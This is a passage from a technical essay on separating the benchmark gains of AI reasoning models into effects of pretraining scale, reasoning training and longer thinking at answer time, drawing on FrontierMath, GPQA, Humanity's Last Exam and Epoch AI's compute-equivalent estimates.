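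The holdout set can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose an OpenAI model scores 10% overall. Without any help from the solutions, it should solve about 5 of the 50 holdout problems, give or take 2. If its real ability were 5% and the rest came from solutions OpenAI had seen, it should solve 2 or 3. The two cases are hard to tell apart with one run, even though the overall score in the second is double the model's real ability. GPT-4o scored under 2%, so it should solve less than one holdout problem on average.

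DeepSeek has no comparable access, and Epoch AI even ran V3.2 on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks, for data security. A comparison of V3 with R1 on FrontierMath would therefore avoid this objection. Unfortunately, R1 is missing from Epoch AI's list, which includes V3 and both models in the OpenAI pair.

### The corrected problems

In 2024, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. That estimate turned out to be far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that human reviewers would check them. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed on 12 June. It changed the set as follows:

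| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original set, so about the same share of the problems used for the old scores of GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-V3 was faulty.

When a reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong. In one published sample, Epoch AI found that several models had correctly answered the problem as worded, but the author had intended a different problem. Such errors probably reduced the measured gain from reasoning training. If no model could score on a faulty problem, the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would reduce the measured gain to 57% of the gain on the sound problems. A measured gain of 3 points would then correspond to about 5 points on the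 sound problems.

The errors are unlikely to have created a false gap between the models. Because the answers are hard to guess, a model would rarely match a wrong reference answer by accident, so McNemar's test usually counts a faulty problem as one that neither model solved. That leaves fewer problems on which the models can differ and makes a real improvement harder to detect. Excluding the faulty problems would not fix the November 2024 comparison, since a model that solved five of the 172 sound ones would still have scored only 2.9%.

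Only new runs can show how the correction changes the pairs, because many of the problems now have different wording or answers. Epoch AI has added corrected scores for "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that collects Epoch AI's posts. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI named the latest Claude Opus models, with Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models to follow, but not GPT-4o, o1 or V3. Earlier, when it repaired a single Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it retested only the models that had scored over 10% on that tier.

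Similar rankings among recent models do not guarantee similar rankings for the old pairs, where a change of three or four problems can decide whether a pair passes. Recent models solve far more of the problems, so comparisons between them depend less on a few answers. Even before the correction, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 110 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (38%) in a test by Epoch AI.

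## Converting the gain into pretraining compute

A gap of 5 points between GPT-4o and o1 shows that the method mattered, but not how much scale it replaced. Matching the gain by pretraining alone might have taken twice the compute or a hundred times as much. In August 2025 Epoch AI expressed the gap as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the control's pretraining compute would have to grow for it to match the reasoning model's score. In the earlier notation, with S for pretraining scale and M for reasoning training, the gain is the number g for which

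f(g × S, 0) = f(S, 1)

Researchers can measure g directly when a model is cheap enough to train many times. In a separate study, Epoch AI trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with and without certain techniques, and compared the compute needed to predict text equally well. A gain of 2 meant that the model needed half as much compute with the technique. Repeating this with GPT-4o would cost far too much, so Epoch AI had to infer g for o1 from the scores of existing models.

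### From a score to an amount of compute

The method has four steps:

1. Take the conventional models of one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and record each one's pretraining compute and its score on a single test.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that maps compute to score.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that compute by the control's.

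A simple sigmoid is

p = 1 / (1 + (S₅₀/S)^a)

where p is the score as a fraction, S₅₀ is the compute at which the curve reaches 50%, and a sets how steeply it rises. Solving for the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, p_R, gives

S* = S₅₀ × (p_R / (1 − p_R))^(1/a)

and the compute-equivalent gain is S* divided by the control's compute.

Suppose the fit gives S₅₀ = 4 units of compute and a = 0.5. A control trained on 1 unit then scores 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If the reasoning model scores 60%, p_R/(1 − p_R) is 1.5 and S* is 4 × 1.5², or 9 units, so the gain is equivalent to a ninefold increase in pretraining compute.

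The answer depends heavily on a. A steeper curve with a = 1 and S₅₀ = 2 also puts the control at 33%, but it reaches 60% at only 3 units, so the same two scores would give a gain of 3. If the control lies exactly on the curve, the calculation shortens to

g = (odds of the reasoning model / odds of the control)^(1/a)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). The two scores fix the ratio of the odds, which is 3 in this example. All the information about scale is in a, and it can come only from conventional models of different sizes.

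### Epoch AI's estimates

On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found a gain of about 9 for o1 at its high thinking setting over the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and a mock AIME competition, and for o1-preview, o1 at a medium setting and o3. The gains were on the order of 10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may not share a base, they ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

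Epoch AI estimates that these reasoning models most likely took less than 20% extra training compute. Its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending assumes a wider range for reasoning training, from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. If o1 used 20% more compute than GPT-4o and performed like a model with nine times as much, each unit of training compute was about 7.5 times as effective on this test. Epoch AI thinks that, at least on these benchmarks, the gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

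The estimate soon became a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses it to explain the drop. In the essay's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and older methods. According to a note in the essay, the factor of 10 is a rough estimate from limited data and changes with the benchmark.

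The gain varies a lot by benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing, which would put the gain there close to 1. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning models. But most benchmarks have answers that are easy to verify, so this share may understate how many real tasks gained little. The factor of 10 therefore describes a few science and mathematics tests and is not a general conversion rate between method and scale.

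### Weak points in the fit

The method needs several conventional models from one company, with known compute and scores on the same test, and few families qualify. Epoch AI had too few data points for DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. There is therefore no pretraining-compute estimate for the gain from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, the best-documented pair. Even with a DeepSeek curve, the comparison would be inconclusive, because V3 had already learned from an R1 model and R1's training included a large supervised stage.

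Even for OpenAI, the compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI, which lists models trained on more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual unit of training compute), estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 based on hardware and training time. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's compute, so Epoch AI inferred a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the model's benchmark scores, using a sigmoid fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

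If the August 2025 calculation also used the figure for GPT-4o, the method is partly circular. GPT-4o's compute would have been estimated from its test scores, so that estimate would be weak evidence of how scores respond to compute. Any error in the figure would also affect the estimated gain. A ninefold gain from 3.8 × 10²⁵ implies that GPT-4o would have matched o1 with 3.4 × 10²⁶ of compute. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending gives GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. With the curve held fixed, dividing 3.4 × 10²⁶ by the ends of that range gives gains of 34 and 7.

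The list of large models has no such estimate for o1 because, as Epoch AI explains, o1's extra computation at answer time makes its scores a poor guide to its training compute. Calculating the compute-equivalent gain means estimating how much compute a conventional model would need to match o1's score, then crediting the excess to reasoning. This is a legitimate way to define the gain, but it includes the effect of longer thinking as well as that of training.

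Epoch AI also warns that the curve hides other algorithmic progress. Developers improve their data and architectures between releases, so a newer model gets more out of each unit of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, accounts for this with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as tmychow assumes, a model released two years after another has 16 times the effective compute for the same physical compute.

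Ignoring differences in efficiency makes the curve too steep. Suppose, in the worked example, that the larger of two conventional models used 10 times the compute of the smaller and was also 3 times as efficient. It would have 30 times the effective compute, but the fit would attribute all of the improvement to the factor of 10. The fitted value of a would then be about 0.74 instead of 0.5, and the calculated gain would fall from 9 to 4.4. Epoch AI therefore thinks it may have underestimated the gain from reasoning.

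The choice of control has the opposite effect for o3. OpenAI's published GPQA scores for the November GPT-4o and o1, combined with a ninefold gain, imply that a is about 0.59. With that value, o3's gain is about 19-fold if the control is GPT-4o and about fivefold if it is GPT-4.1, which is more likely to be the released model's base.

### Why the conversion fails on the two hard tests

Epoch AI did not apply the method to FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, MATH and the mock AIME, conventional models scored over a wide range, so the curve had a slope. On FrontierMath, the conventional models of 2024 stayed below 2%. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, suggests that o3's much higher score shows the potential of better reasoning and more computation at answer time. This may well be right, but scores within a 2-point range give almost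 no evidence of what more pretraining would have done.

Invented counts show how unstable the result becomes. Suppose a control solves 3 of the 290 problems, a reasoning model on the same base solves 14, and a conventional model with 10 times the control's compute supplies the slope:

| Problems the larger conventional model solves | Compute-equivalent gain of the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| 3 | No finite value |
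| 4 | About 270,000 |
| 5 | About 1,100 |
| 6 | About 180 |
| 8 | About 38 |

In the middle of the table, one more or one fewer correct answer changes the estimate by a factor of 6 or more. In each of its two runs on Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved two problems that it missed in the other, so running the same model twice can produce differences of this size.

Humanity's Last Exam has more questions, but the conventional models of 2024 show no upward slope there either. The table sets their scores on the full exam beside Epoch AI's compute estimates:

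| Model | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ operations) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 2.7 |

If anything, scores fall as compute rises. This isn't evidence that more compute lowers scores, because the four models come from four companies rather than one family, and Epoch AI inferred three of the compute figures from benchmark scores. But a curve fitted to these points would never reach o1's 8.0%, so the calculated gain would be meaningless. The difficulty filter makes the problem worse, because it removed most of the questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer reliably.

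### GPT-4.5, the comparison that changes scale

GPT-4.5 provides a check on the conversion that doesn't require fitting a curve to many models. OpenAI (2025) reports in the model's system card that it "scales pre-training further" and that its later training resembled GPT-4o's, with some new supervision techniques. If pretraining scale were the main source of the gains, GPT-4.5 should have done about as well as o1.

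The size of the increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, only 1.7 times GPT-4o's figure, and this estimate was apparently also inferred from scores. Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's spending is instead based on hardware, with 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed, they performed between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within the hardware range and about 5.5 times GPT-4o's figure.

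The hardware estimate deserves more weight because it does not assume how scores respond to compute. If it is right, GPT-4.5 scored lower than the earlier relationship between compute and performance predicts. Fortune (2025) reported that the model never showed a step change in performance across the board, and that OpenAI seemed to have chosen the name to signal an incremental improvement on GPT-4o.

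The scores below come from several testers, so small differences mean little. GPT-4.5's GPQA Diamond score is from Codesota's *GPT-4.5 Preview*, and its AIME score is from DeepBenchmark. Both sites collect published results.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) | Share of o1's gain that GPT-4.5 achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.1 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 79.2 | 39% |
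| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| FrontierMath | Under 2 | – | Not clear | – |

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI appears to have published a FrontierMath score for GPT-4.5, so there is no comparison of scale alone on the test where it would be most useful.

Scale did raise the score on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam's leaderboard, Phan and colleagues report 2.7% for GPT-4o, 5.4% for GPT-4.5 and 8.0% for o1, with 95% intervals of about ±0.6, ±0.9 and ±1.1 points. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is almost five standard errors, and o1's lead over GPT-4.5 is between three and four. DeepBenchmark lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4%, but that figure matches an entry in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard for an earlier edition of the questions, so it should not be compared with o1's 8.0%.

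Some of GPT-4.5's 2.7-point gain may be an effect of the filter, which used GPT-4o but not GPT-4.5. Some of it probably comes from greater knowledge, since the exam tests obscure facts as well as hard reasoning. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, well ahead of both GPT-4o and o1, according to Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*. Because the larger model beat the reasoning model on this test, the claim that reasoning training can replace ten times the pretraining does not hold for recalling facts.

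GPT-4.5 can also supply the slope that the sigmoid needs. If it used r times GPT-4o's compute and both models lie on one curve, the compute-equivalent gain of o1 is

g = r^(L₁/L₂)

where L₁ is the logarithm of o1's odds divided by GPT-4o's, and L₂ is the same quantity for GPT-4.5. On GPQA Diamond, L₁/L₂ is about 1.45. The table applies the formula for three values of r:

| Test | r = 1.7 (from scores) | r = 5 (near ten times GPT-4) | r = 10 |
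|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2.2 | 10 | 28 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 29 | 120 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2.3 | 13 | 38 |

The middle column agrees with Epoch AI's ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond, which is somewhat reassuring because it uses only one step in scale and a different kind of compute estimate. The gain is about three times as large on competition mathematics, where one would expect reasoning training to help most. The choice of r affects the estimated gain even more than the choice of test does.

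The row for Humanity's Last Exam is much weaker than the others. Its last entry is 38, but it could be anywhere from about 20 to 140 within the 95% interval for GPT-4.5's score, before any allowance for the filter or for wrong reference answers. In all three rows, GPT-4.5's new architecture and supervision techniques may have contributed to its scores. If so, scale alone would have done less, and the true gains from reasoning are larger.

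GPT-4.5's scores are thus evidence against the view that more pretraining would have produced o1's results at a similar cost. They do not show that scale had stopped working, since GPT-4.5 achieved between two-fifths and three-quarters of o1's gain on these tests without any reasoning training.

### The speed-up of 2024

Trends over time can be measured without deciding which base a model came from. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI reports a 40% acceleration in that measure in October 2024.

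Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the pattern more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the data up to a certain date, and checking how well each curve predicted the models released in the following six months. On the capabilities index, METR's measure and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. In a later analysis of the capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for conventional models.

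The estimated break in the capabilities index comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so it fits the arrival of reasoning models only loosely. The fitting method may explain the mismatch. If it requires the lines before and after the break to meet, a sudden jump in the index moves the meeting point to before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September would place the break in April.

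Even knowing exactly when the trend broke would not separate the causes, because developers changed several things within a few months. Epoch AI lists more compute at answer time, heavier use of reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. The pretrained bases also changed. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored about 13 points higher on GPQA than the August version of GPT-4o, and o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1. A trend line through each month's best models therefore mixes S and M, just as a comparison between an older model and a newer one does.

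The slower line for conventional models is also an unreliable estimate of what scale alone would have achieved. Once reasoning models led the field, companies had less reason to devote their largest training runs to conventional models, which would flatten the line. Training conventional models on a reasoning model's output, as DeepSeek did with V3, would raise it.

The mathematics index is not independent evidence about FrontierMath either, since Epoch AI built it partly from FrontierMath results. But it does avoid the problem of scores near zero. The index gives each model one ability value, θ, and assumes that the model answers question j correctly with probability σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)), where σ is the sigmoid, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model that solves almost nothing on FrontierMath still gets a usable θ from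 its answers on MATH and the mock AIME. One could fit compute to θ instead of to the FrontierMath score, but this assumes that a single ability governs both easy and hard mathematics.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, is more useful for identifying the cause. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and progress on it has followed one straight line. If larger bases had caused the speed-up elsewhere, we would expect some speed-up here too. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks set up like this, which would explain why the gains appear mainly in mathematics and programming. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a modest change.

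## How much of the gain is longer thinking at answer time

A compute-equivalent gain includes both what a reasoning model gained from training and what it gains from generating far more tokens per question. Separating the two requires scoring the trained model without the extra tokens and, ideally, the control with them.

### How many more tokens reasoning models use

On fairly easy questions, the difference in output length is modest. In *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), o1-preview and GPT-4o took a 19-question Dutch final exam in mathematics. o1-preview generated 53,971 tokens, 3.4 times GPT-4o's 16,071. Its visible answers were slightly shorter than GPT-4o's, so all the extra length was hidden working. GPT-4o scored 66 points out of 76, so o1-preview could gain at most 10.

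*DeepSeek-R1* reports a larger difference on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. R1 used more tokens on harder problems, from under 7,000 on the simpler ones to over 18,000 on the hardest, so it probably uses more than its average on a test like FrontierMath.

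In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in standard mode used 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the control. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so the thinking version used between 20 and 60 times as many tokens as the control.

Phan and colleagues charted average token counts for both kinds of model on Humanity's Last Exam and urged developers to aim for efficiency as well as accuracy. The version of their paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), also groups several reasoning models' responses into bins by length, each covering lengths twice those of the bin before. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with each doubling until about 16,000 tokens (2¹⁴), then fell.

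The fall does not show that thinking past 16,000 tokens does harm, because models think longest about the questions they find hardest. Many of the longest responses are probably to questions the model would have failed anyway. Measuring the effect of length requires running the same questions under different limits. DeepSeek's V4-Flash still gained about 5 points on this exam between its High and Max settings.

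### Separating training from thinking with three runs

Add thinking time T to the earlier notation, so that a score is f(S, M, T). Let T₀ be the number of tokens that the control normally uses and T₁ the larger number that the reasoning model uses. The gain between the two models is then

f(S, 1, T₁) − f(S, 0, T₀) = [f(S, 1, T₁) − f(S, 1, T₀)] + [f(S, 1, T₀) − f(S, 0, T₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from longer thinking and the second is the gain from training. Calculating them requires running the control, the reasoning model with thinking off, and the reasoning model with thinking on. The first bracket compares a network with itself, so doubts about the shared base do not affect it. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* also compares each model with itself to isolate the benefit of additional reasoning. It tests o3-mini at three levels of effort and Gemini 2.5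 Pro with thinking budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens.

Epoch AI applied the three-way comparison to Claude, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the control. It divided the compute-equivalent gain of each thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the gain of the standard version and found that training and thinking contributed about equally.

Compute-equivalent gains are factors, so the two parts multiply rather than add. If the total is about 10 and the parts are equal, each is about √10, or 3.2. Training alone would then be equivalent to about tripling the pretraining compute, and longer thinking would roughly triple it again.

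Training's share of the gain is probably too large, for two reasons. Standard mode writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as the control, so the run with thinking off is not really at T₀. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a later training cutoff than the model used as its control, so part of the difference may come from a better base.

### Ord's reading of the Claude results

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reanalysed the same data in October 2025 and concluded that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain. For each of three tests, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the line's value at the same number of tokens. The difference is the gain from training at equal token use, and the rest of the gain comes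 from longer thinking.

| Test | Gain from training at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's figures also suggest that half or more of the gain Epoch AI counted as training comes from the longer answers of standard mode. On MATH, the longest responses used about 30 times as many tokens as the control's. A gain of 28 points over that range is 28/log₁₀(30), or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, writing 2 to 3 times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points, while training adds 6.

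The method also has weak points. The control used fewer tokens than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in any mode, so Ord had to extend the line beyond the measured points. A straight line also cannot fit scores near 0% or 100%. Ord acknowledges this for the mock AIME, but says thinking still contributes more under any reasonable S-shaped curve.

A more basic question is whether the 28 points should be credited to longer thinking at all. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long chains of reasoning productively. If the control would gain nothing from 30 times as many tokens, the 28 points require both the training and the tokens. Any split between the two is then partly arbitrary, because it depends on which is added first.

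### Why the split matters for cost

The split between gains from training and gains from longer thinking matters most for cost, because a developer pays for training once and for thinking on every question. Training R1 took DeepSeek about 5.5% as many GPU hours as pretraining its base model. On the competition problems, R1 used about 12 times as many tokens per question as GPT-4o, so at equal prices per token each answer would cost about 12 times as much.

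OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 plotted the model's accuracy on AIME against compute for reinforcement learning and, separately, against compute for thinking at answer time. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute in both plots. The plots do not show how much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 came from each kind of compute, because they include only versions of o1 and not GPT-4o, the control.

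Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of each, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking. Ord concludes that most future gains from reinforcement learning will require more tokens per answer, which would raise the cost of using a model by orders of magnitude.

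Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls Ord's framing useful but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Developers can also use long reasoning outputs as training data, as DeepSeek did for V3. Some of the gain a reasoning model gets from extra tokens can therefore carry over to a later model that uses fewer.

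The title of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* contradicts Ord's view. A comment on the essay proposes comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the length of those tasks doubles. If cost grows no faster than task length, the cost per hour of human work replaced is not rising.

### Giving the control as many tokens

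The three runs leave out a fourth score, f(S, 0, T₁), the control with the reasoning model's token budget. Without it, one cannot tell whether reasoning training improved the model or merely made it use more tokens. A conventional model rarely fills thousands of tokens usefully in one answer, so the usual approach is to spread the budget over many attempts at the question and take the most common answer (majority voting).

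*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) gives a clear recipe:

1. Divide the average number of tokens that the more expensive system uses by the average for the baseline, and round up to get K.
2. Run the baseline K times on every task.
3. Use another language model to group equivalent answers, and submit the answer from the largest group.

The recipe tested an agent's software, so its results are not direct evidence about reasoning training. Voting across separate runs changed the baseline's scores by between −0.019 and +0.024, because the runs tended to fail in similar ways.

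For R1 and GPT-4o on the competition problems, K would be 8,793/711, rounded up to 13. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test with 16 votes, which used more tokens in total than R1 did, and GPT-4o's score hardly improved. DeepSeek also tried 64 votes on AIME 2024, for GPT-4o and several other models:

| Model | Single answer (%) | Majority of 64 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
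| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 |

The two distilled models, small open models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, gained far more from voting than GPT-4o did. With enough votes, the winning answer is the one the model is most likely to give, so voting helps only on questions where that answer is right.

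DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can find an error and go back. The GPT-4o results support this, since voting across separate attempts closed only about 4 points of the 70-point gap between GPT-4o and R1.

But R1's control is V3, not GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's published comparison has no voting score for V3. With a single answer, V3 scored 39.2%, between the scores of the two distilled models. If voting helped V3 as much as it helped them, V3 would gain 24 to 30 points and close more than half of its 41-point gap to R1. That is speculative, since the distilled models had learned R1's way of reasoning and V3 had learned it only in part. Still, the failure of voting with GPT-4o does not settle how much voting would narrow the gap between V3 and R1, the best-documented pair.

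Voting might also work differently on the two hard tests. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, so wrong attempts may seldom agree. If a control solves a problem on one attempt in ten and never repeats a wrong answer, two correct answers out of 13 win the vote. The chance of at least two is 1 − 0.9¹³ − 13 × 0.1 × 0.9¹², or about 38%, against 10% for a single attempt. On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the difficulty filter favours questions with a tempting wrong option, so voting would tend to select that option.

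Voting also does not seem to help with factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), voting over 8 to 64 sampled answers had no meaningful effect on models that answered directly. Reinforcement learning did improve the same models' recall, although little of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve recall in ways that repeated sampling cannot.

### Stronger ways to spend the control's tokens

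Majority voting may be a poor use of a large token budget. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on olympiad problems and compared two ways of using 256,000 tokens. One was a majority vote over 16 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The other was a sequential procedure in which the model continued from summaries of its earlier work. The sequential procedure did significantly better, even before the model had any training in it, so the best equal-token control may be a conventional model with software that helps it continue working.

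*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found the opposite for models that already had reasoning training. It compared R1-distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, with and without thinking, and an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size. At comparable token budgets, sampling many answers without thinking beat sampling fewer with it, and the advantage grew with the number of samples. Longer thinking was therefore not the best use of the tokens, even for a model trained to do it. But the answers with and without thinking both came from models distilled from R1, so the result does not show that a control without reasoning training could catch up by sampling.

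According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning usually beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a question, but that the base models recover much of the gap when each gets many. One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to choose solutions that the base could already produce. In this comparison, a question counts as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that someone else picks out the right answer. On FrontierMath, the model has to submit one answer without knowing whether it is right.

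The same paper cites Karan and Du (2025), who avoided this problem by sampling from base models in a different way, with no additional training. They matched or beat versions trained with reinforcement learning on several reasoning tests. The paper also cites a contrary finding that models given prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks the base model could not solve even with many attempts. How much a base model can recover by sampling therefore depends on how long the reinforcement learning lasted and how many tokens the base model may use.

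*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines the effect of reinforcement learning token by token. Given the same unfinished response, a base model and its reinforcement-learned version each pick their most probable next token. The base model writes nearly all the text, and the trained model replaces only about 4% of the tokens, at points where their choices differ. That is still roughly 250 tokens per response in the sample analysed in detail. The low rate suggests that the two models would mostly write the same text, but a few different tokens at a decisive step can change the final answer.

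### Switching thinking off on a hard test

On Humanity's Last Exam, thinking added 30 points to the score of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. With thinking off, V4-Pro led GPT-4o by only 5 points. Even if training had produced all 5, thinking would account for 86% of V4-Pro's 35-point lead with thinking on, which is similar to Ord's shares for Claude on mathematics. But V4-Pro had a much tighter token limit with thinking off, so 86% may be too high.

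A tight limit on response length can badly distort this kind of comparison. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 30.8% on GPQA with reasoning off and 91.2% with it on, while its average response grew from 1,850 tokens to 5,951. That is a gain of 60 points for about three times the tokens, far more than Ord's Claude results would suggest. In the same table, o1 scored only 18.7% on GPQA, against 75.7% in OpenAI's tests. Average responses from o1 and from Grok with reasoning off never exceeded about 2,000 tokens on any test in the study. A limit near that length, which cut off unfinished answers, would explain both low scores, and most of the 60-point gain would then be an effect of the limit, not of longer thinking.

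## How the gain depends on base size and on reinforcement-learning compute

Splitting a gain between training and thinking still leaves both parts measured on one pretrained base. Finding out whether reasoning training adds more to a larger base takes four scores, as in the invented example near the start: two bases of different size, each with and without reasoning training. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's models fill three of the four cells:

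| | No reasoning training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base | GPT-4o, 2.7% | o1, 8.0% |
| Larger base | GPT-4.5, 5.4% | No confirmed model |

GPT-5 may or may not belong in the empty cell, since outside accounts of its base conflict. In the notation used earlier, the quantity that needs all four cells is the interaction:

I = [f(S₂, 1) − f(S₂, 0)] − [f(S₁, 1) − f(S₁, 0)]

If I is zero, scale and method each contribute a fixed amount, and the gain from an old model to a new one is the sum of the two. If I is positive, reasoning training adds more on the larger base. Part of the gain then exists only because both scale and method changed, so the amount due to method alone has no single value. If I is negative, reasoning training adds less on the larger base.

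DeepSeek's V4 models allow a related two-by-two comparison of base size and thinking at answer time. On Humanity's Last Exam, thinking at the Max setting added 26.7 points to the smaller V4-Flash and 30.0 points to V4-Pro, a difference of 3.3 points, or about two standard errors. At the High setting, the difference is 5.5 points. Thinking therefore seems to help somewhat more on the larger base. But both models had full reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training itself works better on a larger base.

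### Points, ratios and odds

Whether an interaction appears can depend on the unit used to measure the gain. The table gives o1's gain over GPT-4o in points, as a ratio of scores and as a ratio of odds.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
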